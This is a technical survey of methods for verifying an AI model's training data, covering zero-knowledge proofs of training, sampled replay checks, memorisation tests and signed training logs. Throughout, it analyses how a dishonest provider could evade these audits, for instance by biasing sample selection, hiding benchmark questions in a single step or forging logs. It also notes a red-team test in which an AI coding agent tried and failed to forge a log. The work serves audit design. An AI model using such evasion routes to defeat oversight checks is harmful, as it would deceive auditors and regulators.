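Fractions have to be converted to whole numbers for the proof, which can change how well a classifier works. One small image classifier had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.4% of test images when divisions were rounded to the nearest whole number, but for only 59.1% when they were rounded down. An auditor should therefore measure error rates on the converted classifier, because the proof covers that version.

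The proof stays short because the checker tests polynomials at a random point instead of going through the grid cell by cell. The provider encodes the grid as these polynomials, commits to them, and reveals their values at that point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at most at *d* points. Sharma works with about 2<sup>255</sup> possible points, so even at a degree of one billion, a wrong polynomial has only about a 1 in 2<sup>225</sup> chance of matching the right one at a random point.

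The provider can derive the point by hashing the statement and everything it has committed to so far, so no live checker has to pick it. This method, the Fiat–Shamir transform, lets a court check the proof years later. Sharma warns that leaving the statement out of the hash breaks soundness, because a cheating provider could then construct the proof first and look for a statement to fit it.

### ZkAudit's audits and what they cost

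An audit in ZkAudit has four steps:

1. The provider publishes commitments to its training records and to the model's weights, along with a proof that training on those records produced those weights.
2. The auditor sends an audit function, which is a predicate that may also use the weights.
3. The provider runs the function and builds a proof that it ran correctly. The proof also covers the hashing of the inputs, so the provider can't run the function on a cleaner dataset than the one it committed to.
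4. The provider publishes the answer and the proof, and anyone can check them against the commitments. Checking one proof takes about 10 milliseconds.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried a copyright audit on flowers-102, a set of 1,020 training photographs of flowers. A program extracts features from each photograph, a list of numbers describing what is in it, and compares them with the features of the copyright holder's image. The proof shows that every training image is sufficiently different from that image. Comparing features instead of files can catch a copy that someone has resized or slightly edited. The researchers also describe a demographic audit, which assigns each item to a group and publishes summary statistics. Both audits require the same amount of proving, which cost $108, or about 10 cents an image.

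These experiments measured the resources an audit requires but did not test its accuracy. The flower data contained no demographic information, and the researchers did not report how often the feature comparison misses a copy or raises a false alarm.

The researchers paid $1.286 an hour for a cloud machine, so $108 covers 84 hours, or about five minutes per image. If the cost grew in proportion, auditing a billion images would cost about $106 million and take about 9,400 such machines a year. This is only an illustration, since costs would differ for text and for other predicates.

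Newer proof systems should be cheaper. One technique, called folding, merges many repetitions of the same computation so that the provider needs to prove only one combined instance. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expected folding to cut their costs by a factor of ten or more, but they had not implemented it, and their estimate was for training. An audit that applies the same function to every record is just as repetitive, so a similar saving would reduce the cost of auditing the billion images to about $11 million.

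More accurate predicates can increase proving time again. Recognising the reworded benchmark questions in the previous section required a language model, and proving that a language model ran correctly is slow. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, give a proving time of 620 seconds for zkLLM, a system that produces such proofs. At 620 seconds per document, one machine would need nearly 20,000 years for a billion documents. A keyword list needs no neural network and should be much faster to prove, but it makes more mistakes.

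### Checking a random sample instead

The copyright audit covers every image, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also audited a film recommender using random samples. To check whether the system was suppressing a particular film, they estimated its rank among all the films. With 600 samples, the audit cost $0.42 and the estimate was guaranteed, at 95% confidence, to be within 5 percentage points. With 14,979 samples, the audit cost $10.59 and the guaranteed margin was 1 point. The actual errors were smaller, at 1.1 and 0.1 points.

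At flowers-102 prices, the 299 samples needed for a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of records would cost about $32. The 12 million samples needed for the same chance of finding one of 250 bad records in a billion would cost about $1.3 million. That is still far less than the $106 million for covering all billion records, but the proof is weaker. A provider with a bad record would have to break the cryptography to pass a proof that covers every record, but could pass one that covers a sample by luck, up to one time in twenty at 95% confidence.

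The provider must not be able to bias random choices in its favor. ZkAudit takes the random order in which the model sees its training data either from a public source of randomness or from the Merkle root. The root would be a poor way to choose an audit sample, because the provider could keep changing the salts until it got a root that produced a sample of only harmless records. If each attempt had a one-in-twenty chance of success, this would take about 20 attempts.

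### The wrong data or the wrong predicate

Even a proof about every committed record misses any file left out of the commitment and any bad record that the predicate doesn't recognise. Some researchers assume the committed data are genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), for example, does not consider providers that freely choose or forge the committed dataset, and describes this limit as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training.

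Preprocessing is a less obvious gap, because developers convert, crop and clean their files before training and may commit only to the result. A provider could strip out the copyright notices that a predicate checks for, then give a valid proof that the committed data contain none. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a complete audit must also establish that the input data are valid and that the provider converted them correctly. They suggest adding other proof systems for database queries and general programs.

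### Records on a list, and records absent from it

Sharma's protocol checks a company's training records against a bank's list of customer records. A match shows that the company has trained on one of the bank's records. The bank produces the proofs for each of the company's records, because only the bank knows the whole list.

Proving that a record is absent from an ordinary Merkle tree is hard because the record could be at any leaf. Sharma therefore uses zero-knowledge sets, invented by Micali, Rabin and Kilian, in which a hash of the record's key determines its position. The tree has 2<sup>128</sup> possible leaves, nearly all of them empty. To prove whether a record is on the list, the bank opens the path from the root to that record's leaf, which is empty if the record is absent. The bank stores only the branches that lead to real records and generates an empty branch when it needs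 one. The auditor sees one path at a time and learns nothing about the other entries.

A provider could also commit to its own corpus in this form. It could then prove to a patient that a particular medical record is absent by opening one empty leaf, without scanning the corpus. But the proof works only for whole records in exactly the stored form, so it would miss the regulator's 500 benchmark questions if they appeared inside longer documents.

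In Sharma's protocol, each record gets a 48-byte key computed only from its contents, so the bank and the company arrive at the same key without exchanging any data. The company can easily evade matching by changing a payment by one cent, which changes the key and leaves the bank able to prove only that the record is absent. The company also publishes an unsalted key for every training record, which lets outsiders test guesses about customers. The bank has to publish its commitment before the company publishes these keys, because otherwise it could copy them into its own list and claim those records as stolen.

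Sharma tested the protocol on training sets of 4,096 credit-card records, with 5% to 100% of each set taken from the bank's list. The auditor classified every record correctly, which shows that the software works when the parties are honest. The test included no forged proofs, so it doesn't show whether the software withstands dishonest parties.

Proofs that a record is absent take longer to check than proofs that it matches. In one set of measurements, the auditor needed about 11.5 milliseconds for an absent record and 4.5 for a matching one, although other timings in the thesis differ. At 11.5 milliseconds each, checking a billion records would take one machine about 133 days. A company that has stolen nothing would need a proof of absence for every record, so its audit would take the longest.

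The most serious gap is that nothing links the company's two commitments to its data, one for the training proof and one for the list check. The company could therefore train on stolen records and publish keys for harmless ones, and both checks would pass. Sharma ranks closing this gap as the top priority for future work.

A licence list needs only proofs of membership, and these can be smaller. For a list of about a trillion entries, the Curve Trees system produces a 2.9-kilobyte proof, compared with about 20 kilobytes in Sharma's protocol. The Curve Trees proof takes longer to check, at 40 milliseconds, and the system can't prove that an entry is absent from the list.

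### Licences, proportions and signed datasets

Auditors may also want to know about the make-up of a dataset, such as how much of it comes from each source. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers a record together with its source, its licence and a digest of how the provider preprocessed it. The provider can then prove that training stayed within a quota for each category. Let *M<sub>bi</sub>* be 1 if record *i* belongs to category *b* and 0 otherwise, and let *e<sub>i</sub>* be the number of times the model trained on record *i* during one pass through the data. For every category *b*, the proof shows that

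```
M_b1 × e_1 + M_b2 × e_2 + ... + M_bn × e_n ≤ quota_b
```

without revealing which records the provider used. A quota of zero for unlicensed text would turn this into a consent audit. But the provider could mislabel a scraped article as licensed, so the labels need to come from someone else.

In ZKPROV, an outside authority, such as a hospital, commits to a dataset and signs the root of that commitment along with a description of the contents. The provider fine-tunes a model on the data, then sends a proof with each of the model's answers. Namazi and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and 800 training examples from a set of biomedical questions. They say that users can verify which authorised dataset the model was trained on without the provider proving every step of training.

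The proof has four parts:

- The hospital's signature on the hidden description is valid.
- The committed weight changes are the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original one.
- The provider correctly multiplied those changes by pseudorandom numbers, derived from secret values it used in its commitments, to produce a kind of fingerprint.
- A hash ties the description to the user's question and the model's answer.

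None of these parts involves the training computation. A provider could obtain the hospital's signed description, fine-tune the model on entirely different data, and still produce all four. The soundness proof does not rule this out, because it defines a forgery as a proof containing a signature on a description that the authority never signed. ZKPROV establishes that the provider has a signed description and knows how its model's weights changed, but not that the dataset caused the change.

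ZKPROV's speed is also hard to judge. Namazi and colleagues report a proving time of 1.45 seconds on a laptop for 32 layers of a model, but 122 seconds in their comparison with other systems. They also give the same three timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets. For fuller assurance, they suggest combining ZKPROV with a proof of the training itself, the computationally intensive step they designed it to avoid.

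## Zero-knowledge proofs that a model was trained on that dataset

A proof about a committed dataset leaves open whether the provider trained the model on that dataset. To close this gap, the provider has to prove the training itself, which ZKPROV leaves out. It commits to the finished model as well as to the dataset, and proves that a declared procedure turns one into the other. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write such a claim as three conditions:

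```
C_D = Com(D; r)      the dataset commitment contains D
C_M = Com(M; s)      the model commitment contains M
M = Train(D)         the declared procedure, run on D, gives exactly M
```

Everyone sees the two commitments and the procedure *Train*. Only the provider sees the dataset *D*, the model *M*, and the random numbers *r* and *s* that hide them.

The third condition covers the words "and on nothing else". *Train* takes no data except *D*, so a provider that had also trained on a hidden file would normally have a different model and could not prove that *Train*(*D*) gives *M*. The proof rules out hidden data only if the declaration fixes everything else that affects the result, including the starting weights, the order of the records and any random choices.

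### One training step as a statement

Neural networks learn in many small steps. In each step, the provider uses some records *x* and the current weights *w* to compute slightly better weights *w'*. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write this as *w'* = *G*(*x*, *w*). The forward pass runs the model on the records and measures its error. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

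Take a model with a single weight, which predicts *w* × *x*. The record has *x* = 2 and a correct answer of *y* = 10. The weight is currently 3, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each move, is one tenth:

```
p = w × x              forward pass        6 = 3 × 2
e = p - y              error              -4 = 6 - 10
g = e × x              backward pass      -8 = -4 × 2
10 × (w - w') = g      update             10 × (3 - 3.8) = -8
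```

The provider proves it knows values that satisfy all four equations. It also proves that the record (2, 10) is under the dataset's Merkle root, that the previous commitment contains the weight 3, and that a new commitment contains 3.8. The next step must start from the new commitment. If the provider secretly trains on another record in between, the weight is no longer 3.8 and the next proof fails.

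The chain of proofs also needs a known starting point, such as a public random seed or a public model. Otherwise the provider could start from weights it had already trained on undeclared data.

### Why training costs more to prove than an answer

To prove that a model gave a certain answer, the provider needs to cover only a forward pass. A proof of a training step must also cover the backward pass, which has two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, one to compute the gradient for the weights and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. It must also cover the optimiser's update, which for Adam, a common choice, includes a square root and a division for every weight. Because the weights change at every step, the provider has to keep making new commitments to them, whereas a finished model needs only one.

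Training also requires finer arithmetic. If a weight's gradient and the learning rate are both 0.01, the weight should change by 0.0001. If the proof stores numbers in units of 1/4,096, that change rounds to zero and the model learns nothing from it. In units of 1/32,768, it rounds to three units, or about 0.00009. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues made their arithmetic eight times finer, the time to prove a training step on one image rose from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, because finer numbers need larger lookup tables.

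Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured what takes up the time in several proof systems. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proofs use whole numbers about 256 bits long, and multiplying two of these takes several ordinary multiplications. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the proving software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. It could run on a chip with 80 gigabytes only because it handled one layer at a time.

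The number of training steps matters even more. According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one chip would need about 124,000 years to prove the forward passes for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, not counting the backward passes.

### What proofs of training have cost so far

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare several of the earlier systems. The first two rows below use their figures, and the VeriLoRA row uses those of Xia and colleagues:

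| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitment |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per iteration |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters | 47.5 to 328.3 seconds per image |
| VeriLoRA, 2025 | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, small added matrices only | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
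| ZKBoost, 2026 | 100 decision trees | 19 to 53 minutes for the whole training |

The rows show how the field has grown, but they don't rank the systems, because the systems differ in hardware, precision, security level and the amount of data per step.

The proof for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, took up 350 megabytes. Kaizen's proof for a neural network was much smaller, at 1.63 megabytes, but each iteration took about 15 minutes to prove, so a run of 10,000 iterations would take 102 days.

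ZkAudit kept costs down by fine-tuning small pretrained models. The training was run in full, but the proof costs are estimates. Proving the training of an image classifier within one percentage point of normal accuracy would cost as little as $282, compared with at least $26,637 for the next cheapest method. At the highest precision tested, accuracy on three image datasets was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

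*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), now called VeriLoRA, brought such proofs to large language models by proving a smaller kind of training called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that can mean training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it, so proving 10,000 steps on the largest model would take about 29 days on one chip. The proof provides no evidence about the data used to train the original weights.

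*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports faster steps, taking 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on two to four chips, and a way to combine the proofs for a whole run into one. Xia and colleagues could not find the model size for these timings, so the timings are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

ZKBoost avoids repeating the training. It covers XGBoost, which builds decision trees from tables of data one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. To grow a tree, XGBoost searches for the best question to ask at each branch. The proof starts from the finished trees and checks that every branch uses the best question, which takes less computation than repeating the search and lets the provider check many trees in parallel. There is no comparable test for a neural network's weights, because many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well.

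Melissaris and colleagues also found soundness gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference. A cheating provider could use the wrap-around in modular arithmetic to reverse the result of a comparison, so that an inferior branch passed as the best one. They closed the gap by checking the range of every intermediate value. Their protocol is also limited because the provider and the checker have to exchange 52 to 154 gigabytes while the proof runs, and nobody else can check the proof afterwards.

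### The mismatch between proofs and chips

AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When a chip runs thousands of calculations at once, the order can vary from run to run, so an honest provider that repeats its training may get slightly different weights, in which case *Train*(*D*) has no single value to prove.

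The arithmetic inside a proof is exact, so the order of additions makes no difference. Waiwitlikhit et al. and Melissaris et al. therefore replaced floating-point training with training in scaled whole numbers, which slightly reduced accuracy. The resulting proof is sound for a model trained that way. But if the provider trained its product with floating-point numbers and then proved a whole-number version of that run, the proof would cover a different model from the one customers use.

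Rounding also breaks a standard shortcut. To check that *C* is the product of two large matrices *A* and *B*, a checker can pick a random vector *r* and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again, and with exact arithmetic it catches almost every wrong answer. With floating-point numbers, the two sides round differently, so the test rejects correct products. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that without the shortcut, fully checking one matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model with 405 billion parameters, would require about 50 trillion constraints.

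In November 2026, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, showed that both the provider and the checker can work approximately. Let *C*(*x*) be the exact result of a computation and *y* the provider's answer. The protocol has an inner tolerance and a larger outer one:

```
|y - C(x)| ≤ inner tolerance:  an honest provider always passes
|y - C(x)| > outer tolerance:  any provider fails, with high probability
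```

Answers between the two may pass or fail. Bitan and colleagues did this earlier for a single large sum, and Das and colleagues extended it to whole networks of additions and multiplications. The main danger is that a cheating provider could shrink its error a little at each check until it looked like rounding. Das and colleagues prevent this by working backwards from the input to set the error limits, so that a large error in the answer almost certainly stays above the limit at every stage. They also give a zero-knowledge version.

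This result is theoretical and includes no timings for training. The honest provider also has to keep its errors well below the outer tolerance. The analysis requires extra bits of precision roughly in proportion to the number of layers of arithmetic, while AI chips often train with 16-bit numbers. Any tolerance also lets a dishonest provider steer the weights somewhat, and small deviations could add up over thousands of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing rounding noise from deliberate deviation as an open problem.

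### A proposal for the largest models

An earlier estimate, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote, put the overhead of proving a frontier training run at about 500,000 times the cost of the training. For a run costing $100 million, that would be $50 trillion. Their own proposal, published in June 2026, aims to cut the overhead to between 2% and 10% by proving only a random sample of the work, using floating-point arithmetic as the chips perform it. It has six parts:

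1. Before training, the provider publishes one hash covering the dataset's root, the root of the starting weights and a private specification. The specification fixes the model's architecture, the optimiser, the order of the data and the random seeds.
2. The provider fixes the order of the additions on its chips, so that a rerun gives exactly the same bits.
3. During training, it hashes six intermediate results per layer at every step and links the hashes into a public chain.
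4. Network taps, which are devices on the cables between machines, hash the traffic independently. In the stronger version of the scheme, the auditor owns them. Without the taps, the provider could invent a consistent chain of hashes for a training run that never took place.
5. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which freezes it. Only then does it reveal a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed decides which steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
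6. The provider reruns the chosen steps from saved weights. It then proves in zero knowledge that the chosen numbers follow from the committed data, weights and specification, and that they agree with the recorded traffic.

Unlike ZkAudit, this scheme keeps the architecture secret. The proof encodes the rounding rules of floating-point arithmetic as constraints, using about 90 for each multiplication and addition. To limit the computation, the auditor checks only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>.

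Even with this sampling, proving one complete step of Llama 3.1 405B's training would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the cost of the training. The auditor therefore samples the steps too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving 10 complete steps and doing 10,600 smaller checks, for about $326,000.

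They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. This timeline and the overhead of 2% to 10% are estimates, not measurements of a working system. They did measure how much fixing the order of additions slowed training, which was 1.6% to 8.2%, but on a model with 7 billion parameters running on eight chips. For the hashing, they assume better-optimised code than they have now.

Large runs often split single matrices among the chips inside one machine, and the estimate leaves out the overhead of making communication between those chips repeatable. With existing software, making it repeatable reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%. The researchers think purpose-built software could avoid most of that loss.

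The greatest uncertainty is the backward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, and their first goal is to produce one for a model with only a million parameters. If that turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Hardware faults are another difficulty. The researchers estimate that chips would silently miscalculate between 100 and 1,000 times during a run of this size. These errors could make an honest provider fail a check or give a dishonest one an excuse for a deliberate change.

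### What sampled checks can miss

Sampling works well against large additions to the data. If the provider secretly trains on *a* times as much data as it committed to, and the auditor checks the inputs of *Q* random steps, the chance of catching it is 1 − *a*<sup>−*Q*</sup>. If the provider doubles the data, the auditor has a 99% chance of catching it after 7 checks. If the provider adds only 10%, the auditor needs 49 checks for the same chance.

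The regulator's 500 benchmark questions are a far smaller addition, and a provider could put all of them into one training step out of 100,000. If the auditor checks 1,000 steps, it has a 1% chance of picking that step. If the provider repeats the questions in ten steps to help the model remember them, the chance of picking at least one is still under 10%. To be 95% sure of catching a single bad step, the auditor would have to check 95,000 steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their guarantee as "detection-grade".

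Claims about content also depend on sampling. Before training, the provider can promise that a public classifier will flag no more than a stated share of the dataset. To support this claim, the provider opens randomly chosen records inside a proof, runs the classifier on them and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the result. Because this checks only a random sample, the auditor could reject a corpus full of weapons recipes but could not establish that a corpus contains none.

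Another gap in the basic protocol is that the provider commits to the starting weights but does not prove that they are random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a proof of where these weights came from as a future upgrade. They also assume that the provider does not collude with whoever controls the taps.

The proposal is for dense pretraining, in which every token passes through all the model's weights. It does not yet cover:

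- Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The choice depends on the data, so the specification cannot fix the whole calculation in advance.
- Reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model learns from outputs it has generated itself.
- Training across several data centres, where different parties may control parts of the network.
- Traffic between chips inside one machine, which the taps cannot see.

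Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard these as extensions that would not change the basic design. They matter a great deal because many current models use mixtures of experts and a lot of reinforcement learning. A provider could pass every check on its pretraining and still add the 500 questions afterwards.

### Proving the score instead of the training

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training by proving a fact about the finished model. In zkLLMPoT, their system, the order of events is important:

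1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The provider commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test questions and sends them to the provider.
4. The provider runs the committed model on the questions and proves that its score is correct, without revealing the weights.

Because the provider commits to the model before seeing the questions, it cannot adjust the model to suit them or substitute a better one. The proof covers only a forward pass, so the computation it requires does not depend on how long training took. For a test sequence of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, the commitment takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the provider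 can reuse it in later audits.

Liang and colleagues got these times by adding up separate benchmarks for the main operations, run on artificial inputs of the right size. They did not time a complete proof for a real model. The proof also uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, and this copy's score may differ slightly from the original's.

The statement being proved contains no training dataset, backward pass or optimiser, although the name includes "proof of training". A provider could train on stolen medical records, commit to the resulting model and truthfully prove an excellent score. An auditor could not use the proof to distinguish this provider from one that reached the same score with licensed data.

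The regulator could still use the protocol to look for contamination. It could write 500 new questions of the same difficulty, keep them secret until the provider had committed to the model, and compare the model's scores on the new and original questions. A much lower score on the new questions would suggest that the model had seen the old ones. Each new set works only once, because the provider sees the questions. The protocol can also prove how well the model predicts a particular text. An unusually good prediction suggests that the model has memorised the text, but the text may have been in the training data even if the prediction is ordinary.

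## Checking training by replaying sampled steps

A provider can also give evidence of its training by keeping a log as it trains and letting someone rerun a few of the logged steps. Rerunning a step takes about as long as running it the first time, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long. However, whoever reruns a step needs its data, and the steps that nobody reruns go unchecked.

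### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a log to settle disputes over who trained a model. The owner can log the training as it happens, but a thief who copies only the finished weights has no such log. It contains checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals), a list of the records used in each step, hashes of those records, and settings such as the learning rate.

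The auditor first tests statistically whether the starting weights look random. For each pass through the data, it then finds the two checkpoints between which the weights changed most. It repeats the logged steps from the earlier checkpoint and accepts the result if the weights are close enough to those of the later one.

The auditor has to allow some difference because chips round slightly differently from run to run. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on small image classifiers. Rerunning a single step gave weights that differed from the originals by about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained models. Rerunning all 78,000 steps from the same start gave a difference of 96% of that distance. An auditor can therefore check short stretches of training this way, but not the final weights of a full rerun.

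A provider with private data can publish only the hashes at first and hand over records when the auditor asks for them, but over a long training run the auditor still sees much of the data. If the auditor reruns 1% of the steps in each of 200 passes through the data, a given record has a 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> chance of appearing in at least one rerun step, so the auditor sees about 87% of the dataset.

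Later researchers found ways to pass these checks with a false log (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023). The scheme also suits ownership disputes better than data audits. Rerunning the steps with the largest changes is a good way to catch a thief who has taken shortcuts, but a few benchmark questions mixed into an ordinary batch may not cause a large change, in which case the auditor would have no reason to pick that step.

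### A memorisation test

Choi and colleagues wanted evidence of which data produced a model, even if the provider was willing to use more computation on deception than on training. The provider hands over a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. Rerunning every stretch between checkpoints would take as much computation as the original training, so they looked for a test that needed less computation and that an auditor could apply to every stretch.

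The test uses the fact that a model predicts text better just after training on it. For a record *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define memorisation as

```
M(d, W) = average loss on held-out records - loss on d
```

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose the average loss on held-out records is 3.2 at two successive checkpoints, and the loss on *d* falls from 3.2 to 3.1. Memorisation of *d* has risen from 0 to 0.1, which suggests that the provider trained on *d* between the two checkpoints.

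Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. On average, memorisation of each stretch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. They found the same pattern in public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

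This test exposes several kinds of false transcript. If a provider joins the start of one run to the end of another, the later checkpoints show no memorization of the earlier data. If it invents checkpoints by averaging real ones, the peaks disappear. The test could also distinguish stretches where the provider had trained on all the declared data from ones where it had skipped as little as 5%.

The auditor needs losses for only 1% of the records in each stretch, plus comparison records. That makes four sets of losses, each covering 1% of the data. Computing losses takes a third as much computation as training on the same records, so the four sets together take about 1.3% of the computation for the whole run. Retraining just one of the 18 stretches in the GPT-2 experiment would take another 5.6%.

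Undeclared additions are much harder to find because the auditor can't measure the memorisation of records it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single stretch, either 50% more of the same kind of web text or 5% more data consisting of computer code. The memorisation test detected neither addition. The weights did move unusually far over that stretch, which would lead an auditor to rerun it and discover the discrepancy. A smaller addition in a few stretches doesn't cause this unusual movement. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or the insertion of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs.

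In the benchmark case, the regulator knows the 500 questions, so it could measure how well the model has memorised them at every checkpoint and look for a jump. The experiments did not test this use, and so few questions might produce only a small jump.

The auditor must see the training data, the weights and the code, which is the main obstacle to using this method on hidden data. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor will keep all three secret. They suggest that the parties could instead run the checks on a cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection, with the provider giving the auditor only hashes. The auditor also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the provider doesn't know that data in advance.

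### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the provider's own machines rerun the steps. They built their system for researchers who want to prove to reviewers which data they used. The system's program runs alongside the training, writes a signed log called a witness, and reruns a random sample of updates as they happen. The auditor checks the log afterwards and doesn't need to repeat any training.

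For each update, the program writes up to five entries:

1. Before the update, it records a short summary, or sketch, of the weights, a hash of the optimiser's stored state, and hashes of the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records a new sketch and a new hash of the optimiser state.
3. It computes a random-looking number from these entries, the previous record and a one-time number for the run. If the result falls below a set rate, which was 1% in the main tests, it checks the update.
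4. In a check, it restores the earlier weights and optimiser state, runs the declared update on the declared batch, and compares the results. It also logs the two values of one randomly chosen weight.
5. If the provider releases a checkpoint, it records a hash of the whole checkpoint and a few sampled weights.

The provider therefore commits to the result of an update before it learns whether the program will check that update. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, and the program signs it with a key it uses only once, which protects the record against later changes. The state after one update must also match the state before the next, so the provider can't train on something else in between and leave it out of the log. The rerun uses the same chips, so it largely avoids the rounding differences that complicate proof-of-learning.

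### The sketch of the weights

Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix *Q* and hash the much smaller result. They do this because saving all the weights at every update would be slow, and an ordinary hash of the weights would change completely if other hardware rounded one weight differently.

Take a row of two weights, 3 and 5, and let *Q* be a single column containing 0.6 and 0.8:

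```
original row (3, 5):    0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8
one weight changed (4, 5):    0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4
both changed (7, 2):    0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.8
```

Changing one weight always changes this sketch, but some changes to both weights cancel out. More generally, Liu and Sharma prove that if *Q* has *l* columns, any change that leaves a row's sketch the same must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in that row. With two or more columns, a provider can't hide a change to just one or two weights, though it might be able to hide a balanced change to many.

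### Asking whether a text was used

The program hashes each batch in two ways. An ordinary secure hash fixes the batch as a whole. A rolling hash, which is quick to update as it moves along a text, covers every run of *L* consecutive tokens. For tokens *d<sub>1</sub>* to *d<sub>L</sub>*, a public base *a* and a large prime *p*, it is

```
(d_1 × a^(L-1) + d_2 × a^(L-2) + ... + d_L) mod p
```

To check whether the provider trained on a passage, the auditor computes the passage's rolling hashes and searches the log for them. If the hashes are there, the passage was almost certainly in the data. If they are missing from a complete log, the provider did not train on that exact sequence of tokens. The regulator could check its 500 questions this way without showing them to the developer, whereas sending the provider a predicate would reveal them.

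Like other text matching, the lookup misses reworded or translated questions, because their hashes differ. It also weakens secrecy, because the formula contains no salt and anyone who sees the log can test guesses about the data.

### What the auditor has to trust

Liu and Sharma define an inclusion attack as training on undeclared data, such as test questions, and an exclusion attack as falsely claiming to have withheld a sample. Their checks protect against both only when the training data are open. When only the weights are open, the checks cover only inclusion attacks, and they offer no check for a model available to the public only through an online service. If a provider keeps its data secret, an auditor can therefore use their checks only for inclusion attacks, and only if the provider shows the auditor the finished weights.

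The auditor also needs the complete starting state, meaning the initial weights and optimiser settings. Liu and Sharma do not prove where these came from. They assume that a provider can't hide much undeclared information in them without the auditor noticing.

The provider could also hide data in the update program. The system therefore compiles each update into a self-contained program, measures its size and records its hash, so that the provider can't store a large dataset there or secretly load one from elsewhere.

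The most demanding assumption is that the provider cannot tamper with the attestation program, which runs on a machine the provider controls. Liu and Sharma scrambled the program's code to make it hard to read or alter, and added checks for changes to the surrounding software, which they describe as "best-effort". If a provider could extract the signing keys or fake a rerun, it could produce a valid log of training that never happened.

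Liu and Sharma asked an AI coding agent, running the model Kimi K3, to forge a log for a model with undeclared training data, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional security audit. The agent's failure is only weak evidence that a company with a strong motive and months to try would also fail. Their formal proof allows for a safer alternative, in which the attestation program produces a zero-knowledge proof that it ran correctly, but they chose the scrambled program because it is faster.

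### Tests and overheads

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training on two chips took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The log grows with the length of training, but the auditor can check it as a stream without storing it all.

To measure detection, they substituted, added or removed training sequences and had the program check 1% of updates. The program almost always caught the changes when they reached the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. For comparison, they also ran the method of Choi and colleagues, which could not reliably detect additions. In these tests, the altered sequences were spread evenly over the run, which favours random checks.

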